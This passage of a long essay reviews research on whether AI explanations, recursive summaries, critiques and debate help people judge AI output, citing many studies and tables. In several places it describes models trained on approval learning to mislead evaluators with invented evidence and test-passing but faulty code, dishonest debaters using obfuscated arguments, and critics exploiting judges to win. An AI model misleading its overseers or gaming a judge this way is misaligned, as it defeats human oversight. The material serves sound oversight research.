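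Missouri required stronger evidence for the choice that nobody could undo. Applying the same rule to the programme would mean refusing any permanent change to attachment until there was clear evidence that people wanted it. But Missouri could treat continued feeding as the safer mistake because Cruzan might have lived another thirty years on it. People who die while the programme is on hold can't benefit from a later decision to go ahead, so refusing is also irreversible for them.

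## Do explanations from AI systems improve human judgment?

If an AI system could explain its plans well enough, people could judge the plans themselves, and nobody would have to decide on their behalf. Hundreds of experiments have tested how people make decisions with help from AI, and many include explanations. Explanations often make people follow the AI more, but less often help them tell better when it is right.

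### How the experiments work

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People first chose an answer alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation, either a written argument or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, and could change their answer again.

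| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people much more accurate. Adding the explanation didn't improve accuracy further, but it made people significantly more confident. They would have done much better by copying the AI's answers, which the researchers had told them were right about 76% of the time.

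Accuracy is a poor measure of judgment because someone who copies a good AI scores well without judging anything. Researchers therefore count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. They call accepting wrong advice *overreliance* and rejecting right advice *underreliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure reliance this way. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

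On a yes-or-no question, if the AI is right with probability p, then

accuracy = p × (rate of following right advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of rejecting wrong advice)

We can measure how well people tell right advice from wrong by subtracting the rate at which they follow wrong advice from the rate at which they follow right advice. The difference is zero for someone who follows all advice.

### What earlier studies found

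Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by having people decide for themselves before they see it. This reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but there was a tradeoff between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Cognitive forcing also mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces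 the technique to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

People may also choose to skip explanations when reading them isn't worth the effort, which could account for some of their overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for getting the task right.

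Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people check the answer, a simple theory that fits much of this. People can check a line drawn through a maze by following it to the exit. But a list of the factors behind a prediction that a student will fail doesn't let them check the prediction, because the list could be accurate and the prediction still wrong. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy checking, however the answer is explained.

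Explanations aside, adding a person to an AI often makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

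In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies, which come from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. That result is exploratory, and it doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgment, because people would also gain by following a more accurate AI more often.

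### Following more without judging better

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI examined the photographs and technical details and then advised them, and some people also saw its reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, though that drop is small enough to be due to chance. The explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, which is a real gain for someone buying a car, but Mishra and colleagues warn against reading it as better judgment, because they found no detectable difference between the explanations' effects on right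 and wrong advice.

Whether that is good depends on how often the AI is right. People who saw the fullest display, with explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did in the study, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy from 49.8% to 45.9%.

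The separate verdicts had a worse effect than the explanations. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. A council that asked three copies of one system about a dam might likewise be reassured by their agreement without good reason.

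Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed the accuracy of people's predictions.

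People did follow the AI more when they saw explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, may have put people off. Marusich and colleagues also found that reliance rose at least as much for the AI's wrong predictions as for its right ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

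### Explanations that people can check

Other experiments gave people something to check an AI's answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. People saw an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes with links to sources. Explanations made them agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

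*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents that the AI had relied on. Some also saw an explanation of its verdict, and others saw an explanation of why it was more or less certain. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict.

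The table puts these results beside the ones for used cars.

| Experiment | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
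| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | +9.9 |
| | Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | +12.3 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence | 72.8% | 35.5% | +37.3 |
| | Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | +36.6 |
| | Evidence and reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | +39.3 |

(The negative numbers arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible.)

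People told right advice from wrong much better in the experiment by Warren and colleagues than in the other two. The documents probably help explain this, but the tasks also differed, and every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. The experiment by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence because the same people answered questions with and without sources. But 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. Some may have judged the answer by whether it had links at all, which wouldn't work if every wrong answer had links too.

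Contradictions in an explanation can also help people reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used 12 explanations for wrong answers, three of which contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes and then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. More capable models will presumably contradict themselves less often, so fewer of their wrong answers would come with this clue.

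Explanations worked best in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Eighty people saw answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read its explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answers. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the others. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's.

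This is a real improvement in judgment, although each group had only 20 people. Fok and Weld's theory may explain why judgment improved here but not on the visual puzzles. A reader can compare an argument about a short passage with the passage itself and notice a step that doesn't follow. Checking a verbal description of a pattern of shapes is harder. But even on the logic questions, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

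### When should an AI argue against itself?

An explanation can also give reasons to doubt the answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve 30 problems with an AI and rate their trust in it after each one. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

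When trust was high, the researchers had the AI add reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20% when people had at first disagreed with the AI. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. When trust was low, explanations supporting the answer helped people stop rejecting good advice. Always showing either kind of explanation was less useful, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

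This suggests that a system should argue for its plan when people are too suspicious and against it when they are too trusting. But someone has to know whether people are too suspicious or too trusting. In the experiments, people learned the correct answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust. They wouldn't get this kind of feedback on the long-life programme for many decades, and they might never get it on whether the new attachments were worth having.

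### Feeling that one understands

People other than patients also overestimate how well they understand things. In a series of studies from 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a detailed account of how each one works, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings fell, because writing the account showed them how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

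An explanation from an AI could strengthen the illusion, because the reader gets a complete account without producing any of it. In the visual puzzle experiment, confidence rose after the explanation but accuracy did not. Mishra and colleagues cite studies finding that explanations made people overestimate how well they understood an AI system, and that even explanations with no useful content increased trust.

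Feeling informed also affects what people do next. Kim and colleagues asked people how likely they were to ask a follow-up question. When the AI gave a correct answer without sources, 71.4% said they would probably ask a follow-up if there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% if there was one. The figures for wrong answers were almost the same. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Reading less is sensible if the explanation is a good summary. But someone ruling on an unfamiliar plan may need to keep asking questions, and a satisfying explanation could lead them to stop too early.

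One possible remedy, based on Rozenblit and Keil's method, is to have people explain the plan themselves before they rule on it. Explaining a treatment back to their doctor has helped patients, and explaining a plan would at least show people which parts of it they can't explain.

### Explanations trained on approval

In most of these experiments, nobody had deliberately trained the AI to persuade the particular people reading its explanations. But developers commonly train language models on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. By Goodhart's law, a model trained this way might learn to seem right without being right more often.

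*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, using an argument the model provided. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points and the share of programs by 14, but the model was hardly any more accurate.

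The model's wrong answers were more convincing after training. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of them before training and 65.1% after. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. It also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people ran but failed others. Wen and colleagues did not intend to train the model to mislead anyone.

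Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge in their full post that they have only partial evidence that fixing the bugs would overturn the findings. The programming result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the training rewarded programs for passing just the two simplest tests.

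Chandna and colleagues object to Wen and colleagues' evidence that training on approval can reward misleading people, not to the claim itself, so Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how large the effect usually is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, far more than before. On a test about marketplace products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

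### What if there is no right answer?

Nearly all of these tasks have a known right answer, so researchers can tell when people should have relied on the AI and when they shouldn't have. They can't do this for a pure value question. If someone changes their mind after reading an AI's case for building a dam, they may have been too trusting, or they may have learned something about what they care about.

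An experiment on tutoring comes closest to testing a value question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether various comments were effective praise for a student. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. The AI's answers matched theirs 80% of the time. When it also gave written reasons, people followed more of its wrong advice and rejected less of its right advice, so their accuracy didn't significantly change.

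The trained tutors agreed with the answer key slightly less often than the others (71.2% versus 74.7%), partly because they overrode the AI more. On a logic question, lower agreement would mean more mistakes, but some of these tutors may have had a different idea of good praise. That may not explain every disagreement, because whether praise motivates students is partly a factual question.

The experiments apply most directly to the factual beliefs behind a ruling. A system that explains why a dam would flood only two villages could persuade residents whether or not the claim is true. Seeing the maps and water levels would help them more, as long as somebody looks at them. Since factual questions like this have right answers, officials could also test residents' judgment by putting a deliberate mistake in a practice explanation and counting how many people catch it.

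People can check an explanation of their preferences only against their own convictions, but that can be enough. Someone who reads that the valley is the last place where local children can swim may recognise at once that this matters to them, just as the business students recognised objectives they had forgotten to list. Explanations could therefore improve rulings on reducible questions, even though there is no answer key to prove it.

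Researchers could also test for undue influence without knowing which ruling is right. They could give half the residents an explained recommendation to build the dam and the other half an equally careful recommendation not to. If most people in each half followed the recommendation, the system would in effect be making the ruling. This result wouldn't show which ruling was better, and being moved by a good argument isn't a fault. For a fairer test, researchers might then show everyone the opposing case and see who changes their mind, which is close to having two systems argue before a judge.

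People have neither documents nor settled convictions to check an explanation of the long-life programme's new attachments against. The system could sincerely tell them that they would "love more widely", in an explanation that was clear, consistent and pleasant to read. Wen and colleagues could compare approval with correctness, but nobody has an answer key for the new attachments. If developers trained a system on how well people liked its account of them, approval would rise whether the account informed people or misled them, and nobody could tell which had happened.

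## Do summaries, critiques and debates help a less able judge?

When a system explains its own plan, nobody in the conversation has a reason to point out its flaws. Researchers have proposed other aids, such as summaries that people can check piece by piece, critiques from a second system, or a debate between two systems. These methods, called *scalable oversight*, aim to let people use AI to judge work they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

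### Summaries built from summaries

Suppose the forecast for the long-life programme runs to 60,000 pages. A system could split it into short passages, summarise each one, then join the summaries and summarise those, repeating until one page is left. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Someone can check any one summary against the few pages it was made from, without reading the whole book. The results were modest by today's standards. Only 5% of the time did people who had read the books give the final summaries 6 out of 7, which is about the average for summaries written by people.

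Current models write much better summaries, but an important detail still has to be kept at every level. If each round keeps 90% of what matters, four rounds keep about 66%. Checking each summary separately won't necessarily catch the loss, because some details matter only in combination. For example, one passage might say that nobody can safely stop the treatment in its first ten years, and another that many people want to stop after two. Someone who saw only one of these passages could think it was minor.

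Models also tend to make findings sound broader than they are. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, and most models did so even when asked to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. A typical case would be turning "patients in this trial stayed close to their families" into "patients stay close to their families". Those models are old, but the medical consent texts from Beijing show that a 2026 model can still add claims that its source doesn't support.

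### Critiques and smaller questions

A second system can list the faults in a plan or summary, and people may find it easier to check those faults than to spot them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented some problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will still find the flaws as models improve. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

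People can also split a question into parts, an approach that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls "factored cognition". A council might divide its question about the dam into how many homes would flood, what the electricity would cost and what would happen to the fish. In a related method called amplification, an AI answers the parts, a person combines the answers, and the AI trains on the result so that it can answer harder questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei point out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that amplification depends on somebody asking the right smaller questions. People ruling on the long-life programme, for example, might never ask about attachment.

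### How a debate works

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate partly to address this problem, since an opponent can raise points the person didn't think to ask about. Two copies of an AI system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each copy only for winning.

In an example from "AI safety via debate", someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system has no further argument that it expects to change the person's mind. The person has heard only one line of argument, but if both systems are good at debating, each has used its best objection.

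Counting prime numbers is an example of how debate could let a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts have to add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half and give counts for each part. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

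Irving and colleagues relate this to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Let H be a judge who can only do quick checks. If one system offers an answer for H to check, H can settle problems such as a very large sudoku, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate with two statements, the system arguing for "yes" to question q can win if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y,

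H(q, x, y) = 1

where 1 means that the judge is convinced. With more rounds, perfect debaters can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

All this depends on a claim about people that no theorem can establish: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate also works less well for forecasts than for primes. About 20 halvings would narrow a million-step forecast to one disputed step, but only if nothing in the forecast depends on chance. Otherwise, as Irving and his co-authors acknowledge, a dishonest system could assume luck slightly in its favour at every step, so that each step looked plausible even though the overall outcome was extremely unlikely.

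### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Bob could find Alice's mistake because he could count the primes himself. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which the honest side can't find the mistake.

Suppose a system claims that the long-life programme won't make people lonelier, and supports this with an argument of a thousand steps, one of which is false. Its opponent has other evidence showing that the conclusion is wrong, but can't identify the false step. If the opponent attacks a step at random, it will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. If it says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether it's right, because it could make the same complaint about a sound argument. The first system may not be able to find the mistake either, in which case questioning it won't help.

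Theorists have made some progress on debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation. Elasky and his co-authors describe a 2025 variant, prover–estimator debate, that aims to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments.

These results assume a judge who carries out each check reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person checking a single model. It allows for mistakes by the person, and its guarantees depend on how often they happen. Someone who gets 2% of checks wrong has about a 67% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

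### Experiments that hid information from the judge

Most early experiments let the debaters read something the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. In each debate, one debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one.

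Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. When the debaters were copies of GPT-4, debate did no better than the single adviser (78% against 80%), partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. In 46% of the human debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake a better debater might avoid. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and more skilled debating might not fix that.

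*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with better AI debaters. People were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for debate, because it suggests that competition can make persuasive skill help judges reach the truth.

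But the judges in these two experiments lacked only the text. Anyone who could follow the debate could have answered the question by reading the story, so the results apply to missing facts and are weak evidence about consequences or concepts that people can't follow. When nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps less reliably. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate beat a single adviser, but whether it beat the judge answering alone depended on the task.

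### Experiments with less able judges

Two later experiments come closer to the problem of judging a superior system, because the human judges knew much less about the subject than the AI did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. The AI debaters could cite scientific sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. When judges with mainstream views started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were right.

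In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life", without hiding any information from them. Claude Opus 4.5 was used for both debaters. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not significantly change it.

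| Experiment | Debaters | Their advantage over the human judge | Right after a single adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | Hidden story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | Knowledge, plus scientific sources | 60.0% | 70.1% |
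| Carro and colleagues | AI | Knowledge and general ability | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The last row fits the problem best, and its judges did only slightly better than chance. Even there, most people could presumably have found the answer with an afternoon's reading. The comparison also favors debate, because the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An honest adviser who is usually right could be more useful than a debate in which one side always defends a wrong answer. Irving and his colleagues' original proposal avoids this by letting both systems argue for the same answer.

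In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts regardless of which side was right.

Researchers can create a real gap in reasoning ability by using weaker AI models as judges. Elasky and his co-authors did this with programming and logic problems, where the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, and had no effect in the other two. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

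In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, judges mostly summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern held, it would be a serious problem for people. A resident can check an objection about flooded homes against a map, but someone ruling on the long-life programme would often have no way to check one and could only decide whether to believe it.

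Debate may also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging whether to accept its answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, a case of Goodhart's law. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

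However, in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long objections, which the judge found convincing. The researchers had to limit the length of objections, and they think a critic will probably exploit the judge by default. A limit of 150 words may leave enough room to explain a maths mistake but far too little to explain a new form of attachment.

### What happens as the gap widens?

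Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G at some task and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind at the task would therefore win about 9% of the time. But the gap in oversight skill can differ from the gap in general ability. Engels and his co-authors had AI models play four oversight games, including one about spotting hidden flaws in code, and measured how much general ability helped each side. In debate, it helped the judges but barely helped the debaters.

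They then considered doing this in stages, where a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Each smaller stage is safer, but all of them have to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of stages for a general gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate and no more than 13.5% of the time for the other three games. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

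All the players in these games were AI models, so the figures are a poor guide to how well people would do. The games also used questions with known answers, and the figures apply only if the debaters compete instead of cooperating to fool the judge. Still, a success rate of about half in the most favourable game is a weak basis for a ruling that nobody can reverse.

### Do people still add anything to a strong model?

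People can still help an AI judge that is more accurate than they are by catching different mistakes. In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and his co-authors let people decide the 280 of 1,918 cases in which the AI was least confident. The raters' majority vote was right in 71.3% of those cases, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting people decide them raised accuracy across all cases from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw evidence the AI had found. When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. As people became better at the task, even the evidence alone stopped helping.

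In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues looked for the same effect on 3,957 items from harder tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI 65.3%. But on 12.7% of the items the people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%. None of the methods tested for choosing between them consistently came close to that score.

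People were less accurate on items the AI got wrong when they had its assistance. In one version, the system split each task into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. Overall human accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In another version, people saw up to three possible answers with reasons, and their accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not design these as controlled comparisons, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these drops.

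Splitting a task is meant to give people pieces they can judge for themselves. But on one set of questions about different cultures, the system had already filled in 96% of the pieces, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. A council could make the same mistake with the dam if it let its AI system supply both the list of smaller questions and nearly all the answers.

### Has anyone tested a value question?

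All the accuracy figures above come from questions with a right answer. Shi and her co-authors label one of their datasets "Alignment / values", but it comes from an emotional intelligence benchmark and has an answer key too. Kenton and his co-authors list value judgments among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, but they tested these methods on maths. Michael and his co-authors warn that debate might work differently on ethical or political questions.

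Carro and her co-authors cite an earlier study of theirs on subjective questions, which found evidence that speaking second can give a debater an advantage. If people change their ruling when the same two speeches come in the opposite order, the ruling partly reflects the order.

The debate over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali is also about a value question. It works because the person can already compare the two holidays, so the systems only have to supply facts about passports. Residents could likewise learn from a debate about the dam that there is a third village the developer forgot to mention, and then decide how much it matters.

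### A debate about the long-life programme

A debate could reveal a lot about the programme. If the system proposing it left out a high death rate or a rule against stopping halfway, its opponent would have every reason to mention it. The opponent could also challenge the weakest step in a forecast and give a less flattering account of anything the proposer had described too kindly.

But a debate can bring out only what at least one system knows and expects to influence the judge. If people don't yet care about some change, neither system gains by raising it, even if people would later consider it the most important one.

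It is less clear how a debate could help people judge questions that involve concepts they lack. Irving and his co-authors suggest that someone who knows no category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can still check a short argument in it, because the logic doesn't depend on what the words mean. Similarly, if both systems agree that the treatment increases one quality, and that this always reduces some quality of attachment, people might confirm that the treatment reduces that quality of attachment. They still wouldn't know whether that reduction was bad. Irving and his co-authors acknowledge that people often use complex concepts in ways that nobody can express as such rules.

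There may be no lie to refute, since "love more widely" and "less devoted to any one person" could both be honest descriptions, and the judge might just prefer one phrase. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that systems exchange evidence and adopt each other's view when persuaded, instead of defending fixed positions. This could settle what the treatment does to people. But if the systems also agreed on whether the change was good, they would have answered the question people were supposed to rule on.

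Irving and his co-authors want judges to reward a system for successfully arguing that a question is too hard to answer. In the holiday debate, one side might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the other would have to name a decisive advantage. In a debate about the new attachments, a system could give both descriptions and point out that people's answers depend on which one they hear. Its opponent would then have to find a reason for approval that people understand and that doesn't depend on the wording. If it couldn't, people would at least know that they were not yet able to rule.

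## What happens when lay people deliberate on technical questions?

In most debate experiments, the judge works alone and has little time. Governments have instead given technical questions to groups of ordinary people, who spend days or months on them with help from human experts. Political scientists call such a group a *minipublic*. Minipublics have given verdicts on abortion, climate policy and the editing of human embryos, and several have recently considered AI. Their verdicts are usually advisory, but they show how people who start out knowing little handle value questions that involve a lot of science.

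### From invitation to verdict

The Danish Board of Technology, then a public body, developed the *consensus conference* and held more than 20 of them between 1987 and 2011. According to Participedia, an online record of such projects, the board invites 2,000 randomly chosen people. Those interested reply with a letter about themselves and their motives. The board narrows the applicants to 120–150 and then to a panel of about 14, with a mix of ages, jobs, education levels and regions.

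The panel spends two weekends studying the subject and writing questions for experts. The panel also helps choose the experts, and Process Arts' *Consensus Conference*, a guide for organisers, advises picking experts who will bring out the essential disagreements. At the public conference, the experts answer the panel's questions and take new ones. The panel then withdraws to write its recommendations, which often takes until the early hours, according to *Consensus Conferences*.

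Other formats differ mainly in size and in who controls the agenda:

| Format | Typical size | Time | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 12–16 people | Two weekends, then 2–4 days | A report that the whole panel agrees on |
| Citizens' jury | Up to about 24 | Usually several days | Recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | About 40 to 200 | Several weekends, often over months | Votes on recommendations |
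| Deliberative poll | Often several hundred | Usually one weekend | Private answers to a survey, before and after |

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the *deliberative poll*, in which organisers survey a random sample, bring the people together for a long weekend and then repeat the survey. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing papers for balance and accuracy. Participants discuss the arguments in small groups, with moderators trained not to hint at their own opinions, and each group sends questions to panels of experts who disagree with each other. Participants aren't asked to agree on anything. Nobody votes by a show of hands, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without taking part.

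### Abortion in Ireland

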